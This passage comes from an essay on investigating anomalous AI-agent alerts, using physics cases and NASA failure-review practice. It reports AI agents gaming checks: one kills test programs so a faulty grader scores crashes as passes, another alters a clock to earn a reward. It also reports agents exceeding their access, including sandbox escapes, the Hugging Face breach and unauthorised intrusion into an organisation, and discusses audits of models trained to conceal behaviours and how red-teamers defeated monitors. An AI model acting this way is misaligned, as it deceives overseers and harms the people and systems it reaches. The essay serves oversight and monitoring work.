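For an AI agent, the independent record should be one the agent can't alter, such as a firewall log on another machine. Matching times are weak evidence if the suspected cause is active most of the time, as the ROME case showed. Clocks on different machines can also disagree enough to reverse the apparent order of two events.

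### Measuring what remains

Correcting for the fibre alone would have overcorrected, turning an arrival 60 nanoseconds early into one about 13 nanoseconds late. But the oscillator had been running 0.124 parts per million too fast, which shifted the timing by up to 74 nanoseconds in the opposite direction, depending on when a neutrino arrived in the clock's 0.6-second cycle. After Adam and colleagues corrected for both faults, the neutrinos were 6.5 nanoseconds early, which was not significant given statistical and systematic errors of about 7 and 8 nanoseconds.

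Closing the investigation was justified because the explanation matched the anomaly in size, direction and dates, and because OPERA repeated the measurement after the repair. Other experiments could also have contradicted the explanation, but in March 2012 ICARUS, which had its own timing system, reported that seven neutrinos had travelled at the speed of light. By June, four experiments agreed on that speed.

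In the case of the Pioneer 10 and 11 spacecraft, the residual was the main question. Tracking data showed that both were slowing down slightly more than gravity could explain, by about 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. One possible cause was heat. A spacecraft that gives off more heat in one direction gets a tiny push in the other, with an acceleration of

*a* = η*Q*/(*mc*),

where *Q* is the heat given off per second, *m* the spacecraft's mass, *c* the speed of light, and η how strongly the heat favours one direction.

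Physicists considered heat early on as a cause of the Pioneer anomaly, but Anderson, Lau and colleagues, in *Search for a Standard Explanation of the Pioneer Anomaly*, concluded that the data did not support the heat models proposed so far. *A Route to Understanding of the Pioneer Anomaly* then predicted that, if heat was responsible, the effect should fade as the plutonium in the spacecraft's generators decayed, with a half-life of 87.74 years. The 11.5 years of data that physicists had analysed showed no sign of this, but the fuel would have decayed by only about 9% in that time. Over 30 years it would decay by 21%, which might be enough to make the fading visible.

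When physicists recovered more of the tracking data, they found that it fitted better if they assumed the effect faded with time. Turyshev, Toth and colleagues (2012), in *Support for the thermal origin of the Pioneer anomaly*, also modelled Pioneer 10's heat using old blueprints and the temperatures the spacecraft had sent home. The tracking data gave the effect a half-life of about 29 years, and the heat model gave 37 years, give or take 7. Both are much shorter than the plutonium's half-life, because the heat from the electrical equipment fell faster than the fuel decayed.

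The model accounted for about 80% of the extra deceleration. The remaining 20% was within the model's error of 26%, which came mostly from uncertainty about how the generators' paint had aged. Turyshev and colleagues concluded that no statistically significant anomaly remained. This doesn't show that heat caused all of the deceleration, because the effect of a small second cause could still fall within the error. They also listed open questions, including why both spacecraft's rotation had slowed.

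*On the possible onset of the Pioneer anomaly* (2015) disputes the result, attributing only 12 ± 6% of the anomaly to heat and calling it still a mystery. That figure averages two heat models and seems to depend almost entirely on an older estimate of 6% with a small stated error. Turyshev and colleagues' case is stronger because they checked their model against the spacecraft's temperature readings and compared it with a separate estimate from the tracking data. Nobody could remove the heat and fly the spacecraft again, so the explanation had to rest on the size, direction and change over time of the heat's effect.

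### A high score blamed on a faulty grader

Suppose a coding agent passes 65 of 100 tasks, and a new version passes 86. A reviewer remembers that a recent update introduced a fault in the grader, which counts a task as passed if the tests crash before reporting a result. The reviewer suspects that the fault inflated the new version's score.

The team writes down what it should find if the faulty grader explains the high score. The extra passes should come from tasks with no test report, and the score should fall to about 65 with a repaired grader. The faulty grader should also have raised the old version's score by about the same amount. The explanation fails if the new version crashes the tests far more often than the old one.

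| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Look for missing test reports | 14 of the 86 passes have none |
| Regrade the new version's saved work with the repaired grader | 12 of those 14 fail, so the score falls to 74 |
| Grade the old version's saved work with the faulty grader | Its score rises from 65 to 67 |
| Compare the 12 crashes with a process log that the agent cannot edit | Two ran out of memory, and ten came just after the agent's code ended the test program |

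The first two checks confirm that the fault was present and measure its effect. The team regrades saved work, so the agent's randomness does not affect the result. A team that stopped after these checks could publish the corrected score of 74 and record the cause as a grader fault. The score would be right, but the team would not know that the agent's code had stopped the tests in ten tasks.

The third check introduces the fault without the new version, and only two extra passes appear. The fault explains why the grader counted crashes as passes, but not why the new version caused so many crashes. Of the 21 extra passes, the fault alone accounts for about two, ten depended on both the fault and the agent's code, and nine had nothing to do with crashes.

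The ten cases could still have an innocent explanation, because programmers sometimes have ordinary reasons to end a program early. The team should read the transcripts to see whether the agent had looked at the grader's code, and whether it added the command only when its solution was failing. In reruns, the team should count attempts to stop the tests instead of comparing scores. Some reruns should use the faulty grader, because an agent that reads the repaired one and sees that the trick no longer works may not try it.

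The other nine passes may be a real improvement, but the team can't yet explain them. It can run both versions several more times with the repaired grader to see whether the gap persists, and check the newly solved tasks for copied answers.

### Tracing odd behaviour to training

Developers have used similar tests to find out why a model has picked up a strange habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes models that increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, but the word was still rare enough that the rise did not seem alarming. The increase became much more obvious with GPT-5.4.

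Responses in the optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in those responses as in the others. If the models had picked up a fashion from the internet, which was one possible explanation, the word should have been spread fairly evenly across responses.

The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which might have been enough to explain the habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI therefore compared answers that mentioned these creatures with answers to the same training tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the personality tended to give higher scores to the answers that mentioned them.

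This left a third of the goblins unexplained, because they appeared outside the Nerdy personality. OpenAI tracked the words through training and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. It concluded that the habit had spread from responses with those instructions to responses without them, helped by later training on text that earlier models had written.

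That explanation is plausible, but OpenAI does not report the most direct test, which would be training one copy of a model with the reward and one without. Mentions of goblins became less common when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but this took the personality's instructions out of use without undoing the training. GPT-5.5 never had the personality and still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause, and added an instruction against the habit to its coding product.

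In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) retrained OLMo 2, an open model. The model normally refused harmful requests, but it complied about 7% of the time when the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit. The version from before the last stage of training almost never complied with such requests. That stage used 378,341 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. In some pairs, the answer marked as better complied with a harmful request.

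Xiao and Aranguri ranked the pairs by how closely each one's effect on the model's activations matched the change in behaviour. They then repeated the last stage of training with changes to the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs. Removing these pairs lowered the rate of harmful answers to 2.9%, and swapping which answer in each pair counted as better lowered it to 1.7%. Swapping should have the larger effect if the pairs were pushing the model towards compliance. They measured each rate on 12,000 answers, so chance is unlikely to explain drops of this size.

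These pairs therefore caused most of the behaviour, but more than a fifth of it remained after the swap. The ranking may have missed some bad pairs, or something else may have contributed. Ranking the data cost about $30, but each test required repeating the entire last training stage, so Xiao and Aranguri tested only one behaviour thoroughly.

### What audits find and miss

Teams do not always have a suspected cause to test. In an alignment audit, investigators look for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model. Researchers measure how well audits work by planting such behaviour first. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to admit to it. An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, questioned each model and made ten guesses about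 its planted behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

The agent found the planted problem in 35.5% of audits when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to generate varied text for the audited model to continue. Even then it missed the problem 42% of the time, so a clean audit is weak evidence that a known artefact explains everything. A stronger investigator might do better, but behaviour that nobody planted might be harder to recognise.

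More evidence did not always help the auditing agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes had useful evidence but could not tell it from noise or turn it into the right explanation. When the agent received summaries of conversations from another auditing program, it found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it found a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60.

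Finding a cause is harder than finding a behaviour. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one of Anthropic's agents found seven of ten planted behaviours. TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment* reports that another agent identified the root cause of a model's misbehaviour 10% to 13% of the time, or 42% when Anthropic combined the findings of many investigations.

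Anthropic also published the record of one such investigation, which ran for about 780 turns. The agent first blamed a commercial bias in the model's training rewards, then documents about fictional research studies. After finding odd habits in subjects the studies would not have covered, such as sewing and beekeeping, it broadened its explanation to fabricated training material on many subjects. It gave this final explanation a probability of 95%. One of its main pieces of evidence was that written instructions could suppress all the behaviours. But instructions could suppress habits from any of the three sources, so this could not show which explanation was right.

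Investigators can also find a real side effect and miss the problem. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares two methods of describing how a model changed after extra training. In one test, the training had made the model assume that its users were women. Both methods correctly detected that its answers had become shorter and less detailed, but neither detected the assumption. A team that accepted "the extra training lowered the quality" would have correctly explained the change in the answers and still missed the assumption about users.

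### Which tests to run first

No team has time to do 149 reruns for every alert, let alone a new round of training. But some steps take much less time than others, and the quickest use records the team may already have. The times below are rough and depend on the system.

| Typical cost | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Minutes | Write down the predictions and a refuting result |
| Minutes to hours | Check the original logs for the cause, compare the timing, read the agent's commands and list what remains unexplained |
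| Hours | Regrade or replay saved work with the fault removed or introduced |
| Days | Run the agent many more times, with and without the fault |
| Weeks | Retrain the model or build a detailed model of the system |

A team can work down the table until the explanation fails a test or the remaining risk, by the threshold described earlier, no longer justifies the effort of another. Within each row, it should start with a check that could reveal the real problem. In the sandbox case, the team would read the agent's commands before going back to the firewall log.

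A team can run time-consuming tests once for all alerts with the same suspected cause. If reviewers have attributed 300 tickets to a broken firewall rule, the team can test once how that fault affects an ordinary installer. It still has to check each ticket for evidence that the rule was broken at the time and that the agent was running an installer, but a program can do much of that.

The quick steps take much longer when records are poor. Turyshev and colleagues had to recover decades-old data and enter the shape of the spacecraft by hand from blueprints. If a team deletes an agent's commands and submitted work after a week, it may have to rerun the agent to answer a question it could have settled by reading a file.

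## Rules and audits that keep unexplained cases open

A useful record separates what the team suspects from what it has checked. If a ticket can only be open or closed, a reviewer with a likely but untested explanation will probably close it, and the team will forget to run the test. A team that has no time to test an explanation now can still do so later if someone has noted that the test is missing and kept the evidence.

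### What to record

The record of an open case needs at least five entries. In the invented sandbox case, they might look like this:

| Entry | Sandbox case |
|---|---|
| Signal | A connection from the sandbox to an outside server at 14:07, with the agent's commands and the firewall log attached |
| Proposed cause | The firewall rule failed again and a software installer contacted its home server |
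| Test still owed | Check whether the agent ran an installation command just before 14:07, and whether the address belongs to the installer |
| Owner | A named engineer, who reports by Friday |
| What would reopen the case | A connection from this cluster while the firewall rule is working, or to an address that no installer uses |

The reviewer who wrote "known network misconfiguration" filled in only part of the second entry. The last entry is useful after the case is closed, because it limits what people can use the ticket to excuse.

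The record also needs the dates when a case was opened and closed. NASA's software handbook lists both dates, along with severity, as the minimum to record for a defect. A team can use the dates to work out how long its cases stay open and therefore how many it will have to manage at once.

Someone has to save the evidence before anyone repairs anything. In *Guideline for Forming and Operating Failure Review Boards and Anomaly Review Boards*, a handbook for NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, Leitner (2019) tells engineers to stop work after a failure and record the state of the hardware, software and test equipment. Until they have done so, they should not troubleshoot, or even unplug a cable and plug it back in. For an AI agent, the equivalent is to save the container, the prompt, the model version and the logs before anyone fixes a fault such as a broken firewall.

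Outsiders can rarely fill gaps in a developer's records. Public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that these databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought.

### How NASA closes failures it cannot explain

Spacecraft engineers often have to decide whether to launch with a failure they have not explained, and they can rarely inspect the hardware after launch. NASA lets a project close the report on an unexplained failure only if the risk is stated and a manager has accepted it.

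NASA's *Pre-Flight Problem/Failure Reporting Procedures* (1996) describes how Goddard handled problem reports. Anyone who knew of a problem could file a report, but had to do so within 24 hours. The reports also covered minor glitches, because people might otherwise overlook them or think them too trivial to investigate. A board then looked for the cause. Its members included the project manager or a deputy, and the engineer responsible for the failed part.

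The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds NASA's robotic spacecraft, gave each report two ratings, according to NASA's *Risk Rating of Problem/Failure Reports*. The first, from 1 to 3, is how badly the failure would have affected the mission if it had happened in flight. Engineers ignore any backup systems when they choose this rating. The second is how well they understand the cause and how much they trust the repair:

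| Rating | Cause | Repair | Red flag if the effect is significant or major |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Established by analysis or test | Effective and verified | No |
| 2 | Not established | Considered effective against the symptom | No |
| 3 | Known | Doubtful, or treats only the symptom | Yes |
| 4 | Not established | Doubtful | Yes |

A red-flag report must include the symptom, the cause, the possible effect on the mission and the reason for accepting the remaining risk. The project manager signs it, and it comes up again at later formal reviews. Fewer than 5% of reports are red-flagged, so managers can read all of those.

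The most useful part of JPL's method for AI monitors is that it keeps the effect separate from the cause. A reviewer who believes a firewall fault explains everything will naturally call the alert minor. Under JPL's method, the reviewer would first have to say how serious the connection would be if the agent had been looking for a way out. The method also ignores backup systems, which rules out the security analyst's reasoning that a blocked action must be fine.

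JPL also has a rule for artefacts. Failures of test equipment get the lowest effect rating, but engineers must correct the cause and then pass the test that failed. A similar rule would require an AI team that blames a broken grader to repair it and run the task again. The rule would give weaker protection for AI than for spacecraft, because an agent that misbehaves in 2% of runs will usually pass a single retest.

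#### When the repair works but the cause is unknown

Rating 2 is harder to apply to AI systems. JPL can use it to close a serious failure without a red flag even if nobody knows the cause, as long as the repair should prevent the symptom. This is reasonable when engineers have replaced a loose part, but an AI agent may look for another way to do what the repair prevented.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that if a model takes a destructive action because it is confused, a simple filter that blocks such actions until a user approves them should be enough, but a model deliberately subverting its controls would get around the filter. OpenAI's July repair, after which the agents soon found another way out, might have qualified for rating 2.

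Goddard's newer guidance is stricter. Leitner red-flags a report whenever engineers cannot determine or correct the root cause. Leitner also red-flags an "unverified failure", which has no evidence beyond the first observation, and a "cannot duplicate", which the project cannot reproduce with the resources it has. Many odd signals from AI agents would fit one of these labels. The labels would let a reviewer admit that a rerun was clean without claiming that the original signal was noise.

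Leitner recommends that the report on an unresolved case explain why the case is unresolved, summarise what the board tried and list the explanations that remain possible. The report should also state plainly that the board could not do what it was asked. Members who disagree can attach a minority report. The handbook warns that first theories often fail, and advises boards to look for information that would refute the leading explanation, since the right one should fit all the data.

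#### What a second reader changes

At JPL, reliability engineers review every failure report, including the risk rating the investigators gave it. Systems engineers also review every report with an unknown cause. On one mission, this review changed the risk rating of 25% of contractors' reports, according to NASA's *Problem/Failure Report Independent Review/Approval*. A quarter of the changed reports, or about 6% of the total, were significant or red-flag cases.

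If AI developers had a similar rate, a second reader would change the rating of a quarter of closed alerts. But NASA does not say which mission this was, how many reports there were or whether the ratings went up or down. A changed rating also shows only that two readers disagreed, and the second may be wrong.

There is little evidence that the system as a whole works. NASA calls the risk ratings "time-proven", and JPL used them on missions including Voyager and Galileo, but NASA offers no comparison with projects that didn't use them. The reason to borrow them is that they require little extra work and make it obvious which failures are unexplained.

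### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI changed how it handles severe alerts about AI agents. Its programs that read chains of thought now notify security and research staff, with a target of 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. The most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If the teams cannot "conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive", OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

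Responders now need a good reason to let a run continue, whereas previously they needed one to stop it. In the earlier worked example, a team that had confirmed the known artefact was left with a 1.9% chance of a real problem. A responder could reasonably have done nothing under the old default, but being 98% sure is arguably not conclusive, so under the new default the run stops.

Stopping at a 1.9% chance of a real problem is worthwhile if missing the problem would do more than about 53 times as much harm as a pause. That is easy to believe when an agent may have broken through a security boundary, because most evaluations can restart later. It is much less plausible for an alert about an agent that used the wrong file name, so the rule makes sense only for severe alerts.

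The rule also allows time for slow tests by holding the run until they finish. Reading an agent's commands may take less than half an hour, but replaying its work with the fault removed will probably take longer. Without the rule, a test that takes a day might never happen, because the run would end first.

NASA's 1996 Goddard procedure gave engineers more freedom. After a failure, they could decide whether to continue, taking into account its severity, how quickly they could diagnose it, the risk to the equipment and the consequences of stopping. NASA gave a test in a thermal vacuum chamber as an example of an operation that is hard to interrupt. This freedom is useful when stopping could do damage, but it also allows engineers to carry on because a familiar cause seems a good enough reason, which OpenAI's rule is meant to prevent.

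#### What the rule leaves open

Whether the rule required a pause on June 27 depends on what "false positive" means. The alert that day was accurate, because the agents had swept the network's ports. If a false positive is an alert that misreports what happened, the term did not apply and the rule would have required a pause. If the term also covers real behaviour with a harmless explanation, "this is the cyber evaluation" might have been enough to keep the run going. OpenAI does not define the term, and the interviews with security analysts described earlier suggest that people often use it in the broader sense.

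It is also unclear whether the rule would have covered the June alert, because OpenAI describes the rule as part of chain-of-thought monitoring and the alert came from a network security tool. The company is separately writing a list of triggers that would include security signals and unauthorised coordination between agents. As of August 2026 it had not finished the list, so it had not settled which alerts count as severe.

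A pause may be too narrow. OpenAI says staff should pause "the relevant activity", which could mean one agent, one evaluation or everything that uses the same server. Stopping only the June run, for example, would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

The rule also sets no conditions for resuming an activity. OpenAI plans to specify who approves a restart, but that doesn't settle what the approver needs to know. A condition taken from the case record would help. The run could resume once the owner had finished the missing test, or once a senior manager had signed a statement accepting the risk.

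A deadline could even encourage dismissals. A researcher has 30 minutes to find a harmless explanation before the experiment stops, and a list of known faults is the fastest place to look. OpenAI could check for this by recording the evidence behind each "false positive" and having someone outside the research team review a sample.

If nobody answers the page, the run currently continues, but OpenAI says it is building a system to end evaluations automatically in that case. It has not said how many severe alerts it expects, so outsiders cannot estimate how much work the rule will interrupt.

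### METR's call, and what companies have done

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, METR proposed a way for outside researchers to investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log incidents in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. It wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly.

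METR wants an investigation to establish what the agent did, under what conditions, and whether it tried to deceive people or would have gone further in other circumstances. METR also wants to know whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR thinks this could take weeks or months, though a narrower first investigation could establish basic facts sooner.

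Wijk and colleagues' investigation of the Hugging Face breach was of the narrower kind. Redwood Research says the agreement limited the investigators to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. How training had produced the behaviour was left to OpenAI.

#### Reviews of past transcripts

OpenAI investigated the training by using models to search millions of past runs for misbehaviour, including the runs that had trained the models involved in the attack. In one example, an agent had to publish a post with a specified update time on a practice social media site that had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, used this to change the time, and earned a reward. A reviewer who noticed only the missing function could have recorded the task as faulty and missed what the training had taught the model.

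OpenAI had tuned the search to the behaviour seen in the incident, so the search should be good at finding repeats of a known problem but gives less assurance about other kinds of problem.

Anthropic reviewed its own cyber evaluations in July and encouraged other developers to do the same. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The July review had covered about 141,000 transcripts that Anthropic believed might involve internet access, but not this one. Staff discovered the gap in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

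The incident had therefore gone unnoticed for about seven months, and it was three months older than any the first search had found. The team found the gap while preparing for an outside review. This is a good argument for outside reviews, because a team has to work out exactly which records exist before it can hand them over.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

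The search was far more thorough than the first, but it could still discard a real case at two stages. The initial scan dropped 98% of the transcripts, and a Claude model judged the rest. That model might be lenient about another Claude's actions, although the self-judgement experiments described earlier found little or no such bias when a model judged actions it had not produced itself.

It is unclear whether METR has finished its own review of these incidents. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR study in November 2026 that it says was separate from METR's probe into the hacking incidents. METR's list of updates, as it stood after an entry on November 5, has no report on Anthropic's incidents. But the list also omits METR's August report on OpenAI, so the missing entry is only weak evidence that the review is unfinished.

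#### A log with few contributions from companies

METR keeps its own log, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intention. It found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents. Of those 24, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports the company publishes with new models. Companies contributed only two cases privately, and did so anonymously.

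Counting cases by company would be misleading because Anthropic's share reflects how much it publishes as well as how its models behave. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

METR judged that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases, because none of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs. This is encouraging, but the log of these cases depends on what people noticed, so it is unlikely to include an agent that hid its actions well. It also contains only actions that somebody has interpreted as deliberate, so it leaves out anomalies with unknown causes, the kind of case a team is most likely to dismiss.

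### Measuring mistaken dismissals

A team can reopen a random sample of closed alerts to estimate how often it dismisses real problems. The auditor should see the original evidence but not the first reviewer's verdict, which might influence the auditor's own.

Suppose a team has closed 10,000 alerts, audits 300 of them at random and finds no mistakes. If 1% of the closures were mistaken, the chance of finding none would be about 5%. The team can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but up to about 100 alerts could still have been wrongly dismissed.

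| Audits, all clean | Highest rate still plausible | Mistaken dismissals that could remain among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The figures are rounded. About 2,600 audits would be enough for the last row, because 3,000 is a large share of 10,000. At an hour each, they would still take one person more than a year.

The result also depends on the auditor recognising every real problem. If the auditor catches only 80% of them, 300 clean audits are consistent with up to about 125 mistaken dismissals instead of 100. Finding three mistakes in 300 audits suggests a rate of 1%, or 100 mistaken dismissals, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 290.

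A team can learn more from the same effort by focusing on the alerts that matter most. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 alerts involved an agent reaching an outside network. If the team audits 300 of those and finds no mistakes, it can be fairly confident that no more than three remain among the 500. It learns nothing about the other 9,500, which may be acceptable if a mistake there would do little harm.

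Random audits work poorly for very rare problems in very large collections. The first scan in Anthropic's second search discarded about 472 million transcripts. Even if 3,000 random audits of these found no errors, an error rate of 0.1%, or about 470,000 transcripts, would still be plausible. An audit also cannot find a case that is missing from the list it samples, so Anthropic could not have found the January incident by reopening any number of transcripts from its July search.

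#### Planting problems

Alternatively, a team can plant problems and count how many the monitors escalate. If they escalate 40 of 50, the detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. The team should also check whether anyone opened the alerts for the other ten, to distinguish problems that reviewers dismissed from those they never saw.

The team can use the detection rate to estimate how many real problems it has missed. If it escalated 30 real problems in the same period, an 80% rate implies a total of about 37 or 38, so it missed seven or eight. The interval gives a range of about four to 15 missed problems.

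An audit with planted problems measures only how reviewers handle similar problems. Some planted problems should occur alongside a real, known fault, because reviewers are most likely to be misled when a familiar explanation is partly true. Suppose a team plants 25 problems alone and 25 alongside a firewall failure, and reviewers escalate 24 of the first group and 16 of the second. The overall escalation rate is 80%, which obscures the drop from 96% to 64% when a known cause is present.

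Planted problems can also make monitors look better than they are. Reviewers may learn to recognise them, and the experiments on rare targets suggest that people are better at finding problems when they are more common. The team should plant them sparingly, over months, and keep the schedule from the reviewers. It also has to tell responders how to quickly confirm that a case was planted, or a test could stop a real experiment.

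The four incidents that staff already knew about served as something like a planted test of Anthropic's second search, which found all of them. That result is compatible with a detection rate as low as about 40%. Anthropic also designed the search after studying those incidents, so the search was likely to do better on them than on new ones.

Outsiders can look for weaknesses that a company would not think to test for. METR reports that one of its researchers and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misalignment. In October 2026 they reported several new vulnerabilities. A METR researcher had done the same at Anthropic earlier in the year, with similar results. Such attacks show how a monitor can fail, but they do not measure its detection rate, because the attackers choose cases they expect to work.

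### The cost of keeping cases open

The strongest practical objection to these rules and audits is the amount of work they require. A team that opens 20 cases a day and takes 14 days to resolve each will have 280 open at any time. If each case takes three hours of work, the team needs 60 hours of work a day, or seven to eight full-time people who could otherwise be improving the monitors or testing the next model.

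The backlog also grows whenever the team resolves fewer cases than arrive. If 20 cases arrive each day and the team resolves 18, the backlog grows by 730 cases in a year. Reviewers would then have the same reason to close cases quickly as analysts with too many alerts. A rule that keeps every case open until someone has tested it could therefore produce more dismissals than it prevents.

Ranking cases by severity is the obvious remedy. If only 5% of them, about the proportion that JPL red-flags, needed a full investigation, one new case a day would qualify and 14 would be open at once. The other 19 a day would get a few minutes of checks, and the team would audit a sample of them. JPL's figure is only a rough guide, because its engineers assign red flags when they close a report, after investigating, whereas an AI team has to rank cases before it investigates them.

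Teams should rank cases by how much harm the behaviour could do if the harmless explanation were wrong. If they rank cases by how suspicious they seem, those with a familiar explanation will end up at the bottom and, in effect, be dismissed.

#### Time limits

A time limit can keep a case from being forgotten. JPL, for example, reviews and rates any report that is still unrated after 60 days. But a limit that closes cases automatically only delays their suppression, because the passage of time is not evidence that the known cause was right. When the limit expires, it is better for the owner to choose between running the test, pausing the activity, and asking a manager to accept the risk in writing.

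Some cases will stay unexplained however long they remain open. The evidence may be gone, or the behaviour may be too rare to reproduce. Marking such a case "closed, cause not established" takes almost no effort. It preserves the most important fact about the case, that its cause is unknown, and keeps it out of the count of confirmed artefacts.

#### Reviewers without a stake in the answer

A second reviewer for every case would add a lot of work, so most teams could use one only for severe cases and a random sample of the rest. Leitner puts expertise first when choosing a review board, and argues that the real concern behind independence is objectivity. At least one member should have no attachment to the design or to a particular outcome. For an AI developer, this might be an engineer from another team whose launch date does not depend on the verdict.

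Reviewers from outside the company are more independent but usually see less. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during its checks. They expect the terms of future reviews to be different. An outsider with that access can test a company's reasoning but cannot reopen a ticket to check whether "known misconfiguration" was the real cause.

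#### When an open case becomes normal

People can also get used to open cases. Before a seal in a booster rocket failed and destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, engineers had found and recorded damage to the seals after several flights. The shuttle kept flying, and each safe return made the damage look more like a normal feature of the rocket, although nobody had removed the cause.

A manager who signs five acceptances of risk every week may not think about each one. The risks also add up. If a company has accepted 50 unexplained cases, each with an independent 2% chance of hiding a real problem, the chance that at least one of them does is about 64%. JPL requires project staff to assess red-flag reports together as well as separately, and an AI developer could do the same before it releases a model.

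Acceptance should also expire when the signal returns. The manager would then have to sign again, on a page that shows the number of earlier occurrences at the top and still lists the missing test below.
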